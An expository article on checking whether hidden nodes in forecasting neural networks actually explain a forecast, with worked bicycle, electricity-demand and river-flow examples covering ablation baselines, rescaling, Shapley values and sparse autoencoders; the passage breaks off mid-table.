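# When a forecasting network's hidden nodes do not explain its forecast, and how to check

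## Hidden nodes and what a faithful explanation of one must say

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers. Training adjusts numbers in the function, called weights, step by step until the outputs come close to known answers. Forecasters use such networks to predict electricity demand, river flow, sales and weather. Hidden nodes, also called hidden units or neurons, sit between the inputs and the output, and each computes a single number. Training, rather than a designer, determines what each hidden node responds to, so people who want to understand a forecast have to find this out afterwards. They often look for a node whose behaviour fits a short label, such as "hot day", and use it to explain the forecast. For example, they might say that the network predicts high demand because its hot-day node was active.

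A faithful explanation of a hidden node must cover both what the node responds to and how it affects the forecast. Evidence that the node responds to hot days does not show that it raised the forecast.

### From inputs to forecast

Take an imaginary network that forecasts tomorrow's hires in a city bicycle scheme. It has two inputs: the temperature $x_1$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $x_2$, which is 1 at the weekend and 0 on weekdays. A hidden node multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own, and passes this weighted sum through an activation function. A common choice is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. What comes out is the node's activation, $h_j$. The output multiplies each activation by that node's outgoing weight, $v_j$, and adds the products to a constant term, $b$:

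$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_j v_j h_j$$

The product $v_j h_j$ is the node's contribution to the forecast. Suppose $b = 300$ and tomorrow is a hot Saturday, with $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 1$.

| Node | Weighted sum | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot day | $10x_1 - 7 = 2$ | 0.88 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Weekend | $6x_2 - 3 = 3$ | 0.95 | 400 | 381 |

The forecast is 300 + 1.8 + 381, or about 683 hires.

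Knittel, Lalama and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets*, call a node positive or negative according to the sign of its outgoing weight. A sigmoid activation never falls below zero, so in their networks a positive node can only raise the prediction and a negative node can only lower it. They also leave out the constant $b$, so that a high prediction requires at least one active positive node.

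An example from Knittel and colleagues shows that a positive node can be active when the prediction is low. Suppose the target peaks when the single input is 0.5 and is low near 0 and 1. A sigmoid node can only rise or only fall as its input increases, so the network may use a positive node to raise the prediction before the peak and a negative node to lower it afterward. When the input is 0.9, the positive node is still fully active, but the negative node offsets it and the prediction is low. They therefore count a node as "contributing" only if it is active, its weighted output is large compared with those of the other positive nodes, and the prediction is high. Their term is narrower than the contribution $v_j h_j$ defined above, which is still large for the positive node at 0.9.

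### What the node responds to, what it adds, and whether it mattered

Someone who explains the 683 hires by the hot-day node may be making any of three claims. A response claim is about which inputs activate the node. A contribution claim is about what the node adds to this output. A dependence claim is the stronger claim that without the node, the output would have differed in a way that matters.

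The response claim is true for the hot-day node. Its activation is 0.007 when the scaled temperature is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.7, and 0.88 on the Saturday in question, and the day of the week has no effect on it. The contribution and dependence claims are false for any ordinary purpose, because the node supplies 1.8 of the 683 forecast hires and the forecast without it is 681. The node adds so little because its outgoing weight is only 2. Studying how the node responds to hot and cold days could not reveal this, because its activation does not depend on the outgoing weight.

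A node can also contribute to a forecast without the resulting decision depending on it. Suppose a third node adds 100 hires when there is a festival, and the scheme sends out an extra van whenever the forecast passes 500. On one festival Saturday, the node adds its 100, but the forecast would have passed 500 without it, so the van would have gone out anyway. We can say whether the output depended on the node only after specifying which feature of the output we mean, the exact figure or the decision based on it.

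In research on labelling nodes, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) make a similar distinction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* separates input-based explanations, which approximate the function from input to activation, from output-based ones, which approximate the function from activation to final output. They describe these as different problems that may need different methods, and report that most existing explanations are input-based. Some newer tools produce both kinds of explanation. For example, the labelling pipeline in *ADAG* (2026) has a language model write one description of the text that activates a neuron and another of the continuations the neuron promotes or suppresses.

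Even a claim about what a node responds to is easy to get wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. One popular check is to show people the pictures that activate the neuron most and ask whether the label fits. "Pet" passes this check, but so does "animal", which is far too broad. Another check is whether the neuron is active wherever the label applies, but "dog" passes that one despite being too narrow. Of the 18 scoring methods they tested, five reliably penalised both labels that were too narrow and labels that were too broad. Checking a "hot day" label therefore means looking at the node's activity on cold days as well.

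Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard for saying that an activation represents a property. Following criteria from Harding, they require that the activation carry information about the property and that the network use this information in its task. They also require that transplanting the activation from an input that has the property into one that lacks it should make the network more likely to mistakenly treat the second input as having it. The hot-day node meets the first requirement but not the second, because it carries information that the network does not use in its forecast.

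### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computed to reach its output. Faithfulness is usually contrasted with plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". As an example of what can go wrong, the paper describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

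An explanation can also be correct about the subject without being faithful to the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu that distinguishes a correct argument for the answer from an accurate description of how the model reached it. People do cycle more in warm weather, so "it will be hot" is a sensible reason to expect many hires, but it is not why this network forecast 683. The converse error is to treat a faithful explanation as a discovery about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that an explanation can accurately report what a model relies on and still leave open whether that feature belongs to the real phenomenon.

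"Faithful" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful when it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful when its steps match the model's internal steps, with intermediate values close to the model's activations at each layer. Suppose we replace the bicycle network's weekend node with two nodes that have the same activation as the original, one with an outgoing weight of 1,000 and the other with −600. Every forecast stays the same, but one node now raises the forecast while the other lowers it. The statement "one weekend node adds 381 hires" reproduces the outputs of both networks but describes the internal steps of only the original. An explanation of a hidden node has to be faithful in the stronger sense, because a claim about a node is a claim about an internal step.

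Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that the results can vary between tasks and models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces the differences between measures to three choices: what to compare, how to score each comparison and how to combine the scores. For a forecasting node, this means deciding, for example, which alternative activation to try, whether to count hires or changed decisions, and which days to average over. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, shows that one prediction often has several correct explanations in terms of its inputs, and that different methods look for different ones without making this explicit.

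### Ablation and the baseline value

The standard test of a dependence claim is ablation: replace the node's activation with some other number, the baseline value, let the rest of the computation run, and see how far the output moves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define the effect as the measured output of the intact model minus the measured output after the replacement. With one hidden layer and baseline value $\tilde{h}_j$, the subtraction leaves

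$$v_j (h_j - \tilde{h}_j).$$

If the baseline is zero, this is simply the node's contribution. Other baselines give other answers. For the weekend node on the hot Saturday they are:

| Baseline value | Activation put in | Fall in forecast | What the Saturday is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 381 | The same network without the node |
| The node's average over a week | 0.31 | 259 | An average day |
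| The node's value on a weekday | 0.05 | 362 | A Saturday that the node registers as a weekday |

Zero looks like the natural choice partly because the node uses a sigmoid. Tanh, another common activation function, runs from −1 to 1, and $\sigma(z) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(z/2)$. The weekend node can therefore be rewritten as a tanh node with an outgoing weight of 200, with the remaining 200 moved into the constant term, without changing any forecast. Yet on a weekday the node contributes +19 hires in the first version and −181 in the second, so the sign of a contribution can depend on where the activation function puts its zero. The difference in contribution between two activations of the node stays the same, and going from weekday to weekend adds 362 hires in both versions.

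The same problem occurs in large networks, where it is harder to see. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) says that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. The common alternatives are mean ablation, which replaces the node's value with its average, and resample ablation, which replaces it with the node's value on another input. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both keep the network closer to its usual range of activations and delete only the information that varies between inputs. A node that adds the same 200 hires every day of the year will therefore show no effect under mean ablation. This is a defect when explaining why the forecast is high at all, but not when explaining why it is higher than usual.

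An ablation result is close to uninterpretable without its baseline value, the value that replaces a node's output, because the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image classifiers, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly produces a prediction, by keeping the circuit and replacing everything else. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampled values. Zeros made the circuit look better because they also removed the components that had been pushing against the prediction.

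### Deeper networks and sparse autoencoders

The formula for $\hat{y}$ works because only addition follows the hidden layer. In a deeper network, Oikarinen and colleagues write the output as the later layers applied jointly to the activations of the node and its neighbours, and there is generally no single outgoing weight to multiply by. Suppose a node in the next layer computes $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$. If $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0, the result is 0, and removing the first node changes nothing. If both are 1, the result is 1, and removing the first node reduces it to 0. The first node's activation and weights are the same in both cases, so its effect also depends on the input and the other nodes. A node's contribution in such networks has to be estimated, and there are several competing ways to measure it.

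Single nodes in large networks are also hard to label, because many are active for several unrelated things. One hypothesis is superposition: the network encodes more concepts than it has nodes in a layer, so concepts have to share them. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. It has nonetheless motivated the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of one layer as a combination of a few features from a large set. If $h$ is now the whole list of activations in the layer, the SAE computes a longer list $z$ of feature activations from it, and from $z$ a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. In the basic version, training minimises

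$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second, with strength $\lambda$, pushes most of the feature activations to zero.

An SAE feature is enough like a node for people to treat it as one. It produces one number for each input. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes it as a pair of weight lists, one that reads from the network to determine whether the feature is active, and one that writes back into the network when it is. Researchers can label it, measure its effect and ablate it, and all three claims apply. The analogy is limited because the features belong to the SAE and not to the network under study, and the reconstruction is inexact. Barez and colleagues also list among the known failures that retraining the SAE from a different random start can yield different features.

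A better label for what a node responds to still does not show whether the forecast depends on that node. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states that evidence about activations alone does not establish that a feature contributes causally, and that showing this requires an intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from a language model completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting the feature with the strongest statistical association to zero barely changed that probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the correct answer less likely.

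They selected this example afterwards for its contrast, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. Their wider tests, on four pairs of models and SAEs, provide better evidence. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, a regression of the output on the feature's activation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 17 to 35 percent of cases. The model's own gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, correctly predicted it in 91 to 97 percent.

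## A two-node demand forecaster whose nodes disagree

Both nodes in the bicycle network raised the forecast. Now imagine a network whose two hidden nodes push in opposite directions. It forecasts how much electricity demand will change between today and tomorrow, in gigawatts (GW). Its inputs are tomorrow's temperature in degrees Celsius, $T$, and the share of workplaces that will be closed, $c$. Both hidden nodes use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, an activation function that leaves a positive weighted sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

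$$h_A = \max(0,\ 0.5T - 10), \qquad h_B = \max(0,\ 2c - 0.5)$$

$$\hat{y} = 0.5 + 0.2\,h_A - 2.0\,h_B$$

Node A becomes active above 20 degrees, so "hot day" is a fair label for it. Node B becomes active when more than a quarter of workplaces close, so we can label it "holiday". Suppose tomorrow is a Saturday and a public holiday, it is 30 degrees, and every workplace is closed.

| Node | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution (GW) |
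|---|---|---|---|
| A, "hot day" | 5.0 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| B, "holiday" | 1.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

The forecast is 0.5 + 1.0 − 3.0 = −1.5, a fall of 1.5 GW.

The network forecasts a fall in demand, but node A pushes the forecast up. An analyst who looks for the most active node will still pick A, which is more than three times as active as B. A does respond to hot weather, as its label says, and a link to demand makes sense because people run air conditioning when it is hot. But "Demand will change because tomorrow is hot" is the wrong explanation for this negative forecast.

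The gross contribution of the two nodes is 1.0 + 3.0 = 4.0 GW, and their net contribution is 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0 GW. The totals differ because A's 1.0 GW cancels 1.0 GW of B's 3.0 GW. Someone who saw only the net figure could not tell this network from one in which B contributes −2.0 GW and A contributes nothing. The remaining 0.5 GW comes from the constant, which belongs to neither node. These figures cover one day, so finding out how often A and B disagree would require checking many forecasts.

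### Ablating each node to zero

| Node ablated to zero | Forecast (GW) | Change (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | |
| A | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| B | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Both | +0.5 | +2.0 |

Without B, the network forecasts a rise, so B drives the forecast fall. Removing A makes that fall steeper, so A was reducing its size.

As in the bicycle network, ablating a node to zero removes exactly its contribution to the forecast. In language models, later layers can offset part of an ablation's effect, so the change in output may not equal the ablated component's contribution.

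### How the baseline changes the verdict

If 70 percent of workplaces close on an average Saturday, B's average Saturday activation is 0.9. When we replace B's activation of 1.5 with this average, its contribution becomes −1.8 and the output is 0.5 + 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.3, so the forecast is still for demand to fall. The direction of the forecast therefore depends on B when the baseline is zero, but not when it is the Saturday average.

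If we replace B's activation with a baseline value $\tilde{h}_B$, the forecast becomes $1.5 - 2.0\,\tilde{h}_B$, which is positive only if the baseline is below 0.75. B's average activation could fall on either side of 0.75, depending on which days are included. If B is at 0.9 on both weekend days and at zero on the other five, its average over the week is about 0.26, and ablating it to that value reverses the forecast again.

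| Value in place of B's 1.5 | Forecast (GW) | What the holiday is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.5 | An equally hot working day |
| 0.26, the weekly average | +1.0 | The average level of B over all days |
| 0.9, the Saturday average | −0.3 | An equally hot average Saturday |

As with the bicycle network's weekend node, each baseline suits a different question. If a grid operator asks why demand will fall at all on such a hot day, zero is a sensible baseline, and the answer is that workplaces are closed. If the operator already expects a fall because it is Saturday and asks why this one is so large, the Saturday average is a better baseline, and it attributes 1.2 GW of the fall to B. *The Explanation Game* (2019), which covers explanations based on a model's inputs, argues that people should choose the baseline deliberately to fit the contrast they want explained, rather than treat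 it as a technical detail.

B is still the driving node with the Saturday averages, but in a weaker sense. If an average Saturday has a temperature of 24 degrees and A's average is 2.0, ablating A to that average gives a forecast of −2.1. Neither ablation reverses the forecast's direction. B counts as the driving node only because ablating it moves the forecast by 1.2 GW, while ablating A moves it by 0.6 GW.

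Mean ablation moves the rest of B's effect into the next layer's constant term. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves that holding a node at a constant value is the same as deleting the node and adjusting that term. Ablating B to zero leaves the constant at 0.5, while ablating it to 0.9 lowers the constant to 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3. The forecast stays negative because the new constant already contains the usual Saturday fall.

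B produces zero whenever a quarter or fewer of workplaces close, so a zero can represent either a missing node or an ordinary working day. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this ambiguity for inputs, where the value that represents "no information" can also be a real input value.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing an activation. Deletion removes what the activation conveyed about the particular input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the rest of the network processes the input as if it were a different one, or a combination unlike anything in training. Setting B to zero on a public holiday does both, because the rest of the network then computes as it would for a working day.

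To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson use the constant that leaves the ablated model's outputs as close as possible, on average, to the original ones. They call this optimal ablation. For a network with a linear output and squared error as the measure of closeness, they show that the best constant is the mean. With outgoing weight $v$ and replacement value $a$, the average squared change in the forecast is

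$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v h - v a)^2\big] = v^2\big(\mathrm{Var}(h) + (\mathbb{E}[h] - a)^2\big),$$

and only the last term depends on $a$. It vanishes when $a$ equals the average activation. For B on Saturdays, using zero instead of 0.9 adds $4 \times 0.81 = 3.24$ to the average squared change. This makes the mean the right baseline for asking how much the network relies on B to tell one Saturday from another.

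When the network after the ablated component is not linear, the mean can be a poor choice even for that purpose. Li and Janson ablated 156 components of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences that the model had to complete with the correct name. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant had 11 percent of the effect of using zero, 18 percent of the effect of using resampled values and 33 percent of the effect of using the mean. They attribute the whole difference to spoofing. If they are right, the usual ablations on this task mostly measured harm done by the replacement value, and a component could look important mainly because of that harm.

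Dropout, a common training method, sets randomly chosen nodes to zero at each step, so the network learns to function with zero standing for a missing node. Li and Janson consider zero ablation an accurate measure of deletion in networks trained this way. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that zero was a better replacement than the mean in networks trained with dropout, but the result was less clear in networks trained with a method that limits their weights instead.

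The baseline does not always matter this much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its main tests on language models with means in place of zeros, and its conclusions held. For groups of large components, the accuracy losses under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97. For groups of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the neurons were selected. These results are good grounds for trusting conclusions about which groups matter more than others, but weaker grounds for trusting a verdict on one forecast, which can flip, as it does here, when the baseline moves from 0.7 to 0.8.

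### Why activation size has no fixed meaning

The comparison that made A look important, 5.0 against 1.5, depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Take node B, multiply its incoming weight and its constant by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

$$h_B' = \max(0,\ 20c - 5), \qquad \hat{y} = 0.5 + 0.2\,h_A - 0.2\,h_B'$$

On the holiday, B's activation is now 15, three times that of A. Its contribution is −0.2 × 15 = −3.0, as before, and the forecast is still −1.5. The same holds for every possible temperature and every share of closed workplaces. For any positive number $s$ and weighted sum $z$,

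$$\frac{v}{s}\max(0,\ s z) = v \max(0,\ z),$$

because multiplying by a positive number never changes whether a sum is above zero. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the proof for any hidden node in a fully connected ReLU network, however many layers it has. A sigmoid node does not allow this, since its activation cannot exceed 1 whatever the weights.

So A is the most active node in one version of the network but not in another that gives the same forecasts. Contributions are the same in both versions, and so are ablation effects, provided the baseline is rescaled with the node. B's Saturday average becomes 9, and 9 × −0.2 is still −1.8.

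Asiaee tested how rescaling affects a method that shrinks a network by removing the hidden nodes whose activations vary least. Asiaee made copies of a ReLU network that differed only in the scale of their nodes, with factors between 0.01 and 100, and compared which nodes the method kept in each copy. The number of nodes kept in both copies, divided by the number kept in either, was 0.35. Choosing nodes at random would have given about a third. When Asiaee multiplied each node's variance by the square of its outgoing weights to get the variance of its contribution, the method kept the same nodes every time.

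*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists two other changes that leave the forecasts unchanged. The first adds a node with an outgoing weight of zero. That node could have an activation of 500, by far the highest in the network, and still contribute nothing. The second duplicates a node and halves the outgoing weight of both copies. With two copies of B, each contributing −1.5, ablating one copy to zero gives a forecast of exactly 0, and only ablating both gives the rise of 1.5 GW. Contributions and single-node ablations change here, as they should, because two nodes now share B's contribution. Testing nodes one at a time can therefore understate the effect of a pair.

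Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, offer some evidence that activation size is a poor guide to importance even in a trained network, where scales may vary less wildly than in Asiaee's copies. They ablated filters in an image classifier, which are groups of nodes that apply the same weights across an image, and compared the effect on the predicted label's score with several quick measures of importance. Over 100 images, activation had a correlation of 0.07 with the ablation effect, while activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the activation, had a correlation of 0.92. In the demand forecaster the gradient is the outgoing weight, so this product is the node's contribution.

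Neither figure is strong evidence. The test covered only the ten filters per image that scored highest on another measure, so it does not show how well activation would do across the whole network. Dhamdhere and colleagues also warn that ablating filters one at a time artificially favours the gradient product. Their more basic objection to activation size does not depend on the experiment. A ReLU activation is never negative, so its size cannot show whether the node pushes the output up or down.

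Designers can also try to train networks in which active nodes rarely oppose the forecast. Knittel and colleagues add a penalty during training for positive nodes that are active when the target is low, and for negative nodes that are active when it is high. On the hot holiday, it would penalize node A. The penalty grows with the square of the activation, which works for the sigmoid nodes in their networks. With ReLU nodes, however, dividing A's incoming weight and constant by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 would cut the penalty to a hundredth without changing any forecast.

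### When the output is a maximum

So far each node's effect has been independent of the other's. The next network has two nodes, C and D, that each compute a figure in gigawatts, and its forecast is the larger figure rather than the sum. If C is at 3.0 and D at 2.8, the network forecasts a rise of max(3.0, 2.8) = 3.0 GW.

Ablating C to zero lowers the forecast only from 3.0 GW to 2.8 GW, because D then supplies most of what C supplied. Ablating D alone changes nothing, but ablating both nodes removes the entire 3.0 GW. The two separate effects add up to 0.2 GW, which leaves 2.8 GW unaccounted for. A different baseline would not help, since replacing C with any value below 2.8 GW gives the same result.

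Shapley values are a way to divide the whole amount between the nodes. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members, and Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply them to hidden nodes. Start with all the nodes ablated, restore them one at a time, and record how much the output changes as each one returns. The change can depend on which nodes are already back, so repeat this for every possible order and take each node's average. For $n$ nodes, with $V(S)$ as the output when only the nodes in the set $S$ are intact, the value of node $i$ is

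$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The sum runs over every set that leaves out node $i$, and the division gives equal weight to each position in the order. With two nodes there are only two orders:

| Order of restoring | Change from C | Change from D |
|---|---|---|
| C, then D | 3.0 − 0 = 3.0 | 3.0 − 3.0 = 0 |
| D, then C | 3.0 − 2.8 = 0.2 | 2.8 − 0 = 2.8 |
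| Average | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The values add up to 3.0 GW. They can be derived without listing the orders, from the properties that uniquely determine the Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou require the values to add up to the total, interchangeable nodes to receive equal values, and a node that never changes anything to receive zero. They also require that if the quantity is a sum of two parts, a node's value is the sum of its values for the parts. Here the 3.0 GW is the sum of 2.8 GW that either node could supply alone and 0.2 GW that only C can supply. The nodes are interchangeable for the 2.8 GW, so each receives 1.4 GW. D never affects the 0.2 GW, so C receives all of it, for a total of 1.6 GW.

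C's value was larger than D's, so the maximum returned C's value. D's entire 1.4 GW share comes from a version of the network in which C is missing, so it does not mean that D supplied that amount of the forecast.

The figure of 3.0 accurately describes what set the output on this occasion. Conductance, the measure that Dhamdhere and colleagues propose, adds up a node's effect over many small steps as the inputs move from a baseline to their actual values. If C and D both start at zero and grow in proportion, C's conductance would also be 3.0 GW, because C is larger than D at every step and so receives all the credit.

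The figure of 0.2 correctly measures how much the forecast depended on C with D in place. An operator needs this number to know whether a fault in C would have upset tomorrow's plans. The figures of 1.6 and 1.4 correctly divide the total between the nodes when each could have produced most of it alone. This division is useful for finding nodes worth studying, because without it D would look irrelevant and C nearly so.

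Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values for this kind of search in Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. That many filters have too many subsets to test them all, so they estimated the values from randomly sampled orderings of the filters. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8 percent. Removing 20 filters at random made no difference. The test supports the ranking of filters by their importance to accuracy across many images, but it did not test which filter determined any one prediction.

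Shapley values also need a baseline, because removing a node still means putting some number in its place. Ghorbani and Zou use a filter's mean output. In the original demand forecaster, where the output is a sum, restoring a node changes the forecast by the same amount in either order. The Shapley values with a zero baseline are therefore the contributions, +1.0 for A and −3.0 for B. With the Saturday averages they are +0.6 and −1.2, and the forecast breaks down as

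$$-1.5 = -0.9 + 0.6 - 1.2,$$

where −0.9 is the average Saturday forecast. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reads such a breakdown, for a model's inputs, as an answer to the question of why the output differs from its average. It adds that no real case need have the average output. There may never have been a Saturday on which this network forecast a fall of 0.9 GW.

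## River-flow networks whose hidden nodes were read as flow components

By the early 2000s, hydrologists were using small neural networks to forecast river flow, often with good results, but many of their colleagues distrusted the networks as black boxes. A conventional river model tracks rain, soil water and groundwater in a way that a hydrologist can inspect, whereas a trained network has only weights. Fernando and Shamseldin (2007), in *Role of Hidden Neurons in A RBF Type ANN in Stream Flow Forecasting*, attribute this distrust mainly to poor understanding of what the hidden nodes do. Several groups responded by looking inside trained networks for processes that hydrologists already recognised.

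Most of these processes were components of a river's flow. Baseflow is water that seeps in slowly from the ground and keeps a river running between storms. Surface flow, or surface runoff, runs over the land and arrives soon after rain. Interflow moves sideways through the soil and arrives later than surface flow. Quickflow is a looser name for whatever arrives fast. A river gauge measures only the total flow, which hydrologists divide into components using conventions or models. A "baseflow" label is therefore hard to check, because there is usually no direct measurement of baseflow to compare the node with.

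### Isolating one node at a time

Wilby, Abrahart and Dawson (2003), in *Detection of conceptual model rainfall–runoff processes inside an artificial neural network*, avoided this difficulty by working with flows whose components they knew. They ran observed daily rainfall and evaporation for the basin of the River Test, in southern England, through a conventional water-balance model, which tracks water as it moves through the soil and the ground. The model gave them daily flow, along with figures for soil moisture, percolation, groundwater recharge and baseflow. They then trained networks to reproduce the model's daily flow, and a network with seven inputs and three hidden nodes could reproduce its broad behaviour.

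The researchers interpreted each hidden node by deleting all the others and recording what the output node produced from the one that remained. They then correlated these outputs with the water-balance model's internal quantities. Different nodes corresponded to quickflow, baseflow, and a threshold in the model's soil moisture account.

This method is the reverse of ablation. When the output node only adds, as in the demand forecaster, the two methods give the same information, because the isolated output is the node's contribution plus the constant, $b + v_j h_j$. They come apart when the output node applies a sigmoid. Suppose the flow is on a scale from 0 to 1, the output node's constant is −3, and three hidden nodes add 2, 2 and 1 to its weighted sum:

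| Hidden nodes kept | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 0.88 |
| Node 1 only | −1 | 0.27 |
| Node 2 only | −1 | 0.27 |
| Node 3 only | −2 | 0.12 |
| None | −3 | 0.05 |

The three isolated outputs add up to 0.66, less than the forecast of 0.88. Node 1 raises the output by 0.22 when it is the only node present, but ablating it from the full network lowers the output by 0.38, from 0.88 to 0.50. Isolated outputs from such a network cannot be added to get the total, as baseflow and surface flow can.

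How much this matters depends on the range of weighted sums the output node receives. Between −1 and 1, the sigmoid stays within 0.02 of the straight line $0.5 + z/4$, so isolated effects nearly add up. In *Neural Network River Flow Forecasting*, See, Shamseldin and Abrahart (2005) studied a network with a sigmoid output node for the River Brosna in Ireland, and found that a linear regression on the hidden nodes' outputs approximated that node very well. The approximation is likely to be worst for extreme flows, where the sigmoid bends. Additivity is therefore worth testing, and *Wavelet analyses of neural networks based river discharge* explicitly examines whether a network can split a river's discharge into fast, middle and slow signals that add up to the total.

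Correlation has a more basic limitation, which remains even when the output node only adds. If $q$ is the quantity to match, such as baseflow, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(b + v_j h_j,\ q) = \mathrm{sign}(v_j)\,\mathrm{corr}(h_j,\ q).$$

A node's correlation with baseflow does not depend on the size of its outgoing weight. A node that adds between 0 and 1 litre per second to the forecast can correlate with baseflow exactly as well as one that adds a thousand times as much. This correlation therefore supports only a response claim, like the hot-day label in the bicycle network.

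Flow components also tend to correlate with each other because rain drives them all. Rain wets the soil, produces quickflow and later feeds baseflow, so a node that follows recent rain may correlate with all three. Ablating the node would test a baseflow label more directly. If the forecast depends on the node for baseflow, dry-weather forecasts should worsen most.

In 2004, another team used correlations to interpret the hidden nodes of a network for the Kentucky River. According to Mittal's later student report on the same question, *Knowledge Extraction from Rainfall-Runoff Artificial Neural Network Models*, the team compared the nodes' responses with the network's inputs and with flow components from a conventional rainfall-runoff model. The team concluded that the nodes approximated processes such as infiltration, baseflow, and quick and delayed surface flow.

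This comparison is weaker than the one for the River Test, where the water-balance model had generated the flows, so its baseflow was correct by construction. The Kentucky flows came from a real river, and the conventional model's baseflow was an estimate. The node could match that estimate closely even if the estimate was inaccurate.

Mittal trained a network on data from 1960 to 1972 for a 10,240-square-kilometre basin in Kentucky, and tested it on data from 1977 to 1989. The inputs were three days of rainfall from five gauges and the flow on the previous three days. Mittal reported support for the idea that hidden nodes specialise, but the report is unreviewed and adds only a little weight.

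### Shares of the flow in the Kapakapanui Stream

Fernando and Shamseldin went beyond correlation and calculated what each hidden node added to the forecast. They studied the Kapakapanui, a New Zealand stream that carries less than 500 litres per second in dry weather and rises quickly after rain. Their network predicted the flow one hour ahead from the flow in the current hour and the previous two. They trained it on one event from October and November 1998 and tested it on four other events.

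The hidden nodes use a radial basis function, which makes a node most active when the inputs are close to a particular point, its centre. With inputs $x_1, x_2, x_3$, a centre at $u_{j1}, u_{j2}, u_{j3}$ and a spread $\sigma_j$, the activation is

$$h_j = \exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{(x_k - u_{jk})^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right).$$

It equals 1 at the centre and falls toward zero in every direction. A node whose centre is at 400 litres per second for all three hours is most active when the stream has been running steadily at that level. The output node only adds, with no constant and no sigmoid. The contributions therefore add up exactly to the forecast, and the objection about isolated outputs does not apply. Fernando and Shamseldin divided each contribution by the forecast to get what they call its proportional contribution:

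$$PC_j = \frac{out_j}{\hat{y}}, \qquad out_j = v_j h_j.$$

With three hidden nodes, the network fitted the training event with an $R^2$ of 0.957, compared with 0.9 for a naive forecast. Across all five events, node 2 usually supplied more than 60 percent of the forecast, and node 3 supplied up to 40 percent. Node 1 supplied little or nothing except at very low flows, where its share reached 20 percent.

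In the event with the lowest flows, node 1 was active mainly at very low flows, node 2 at medium flows and node 3 at high flows. But node 2 supplied most of the forecast at all except high flows, where node 3 supplied most of it. "Responds to very low flow" is therefore a fair label for node 1's activation, even though node 2 supplied most of the forecast at those flows.

The forecasts were also poor at low flows, where node 1 mattered most. For the same event, the root mean square error was as high as 78.2 percent of the mean flow, which Fernando and Shamseldin attribute mainly to the low-flow forecasts. Errors that large are a reason to doubt that node 1 represented how the stream behaves in dry weather.

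### What changes with two nodes instead of three

Fernando and Shamseldin then trained a network with two hidden nodes on the same event. Its errors were similar in size to the previous network's, but it divided the flow differently.

| | Three hidden nodes | Two hidden nodes |
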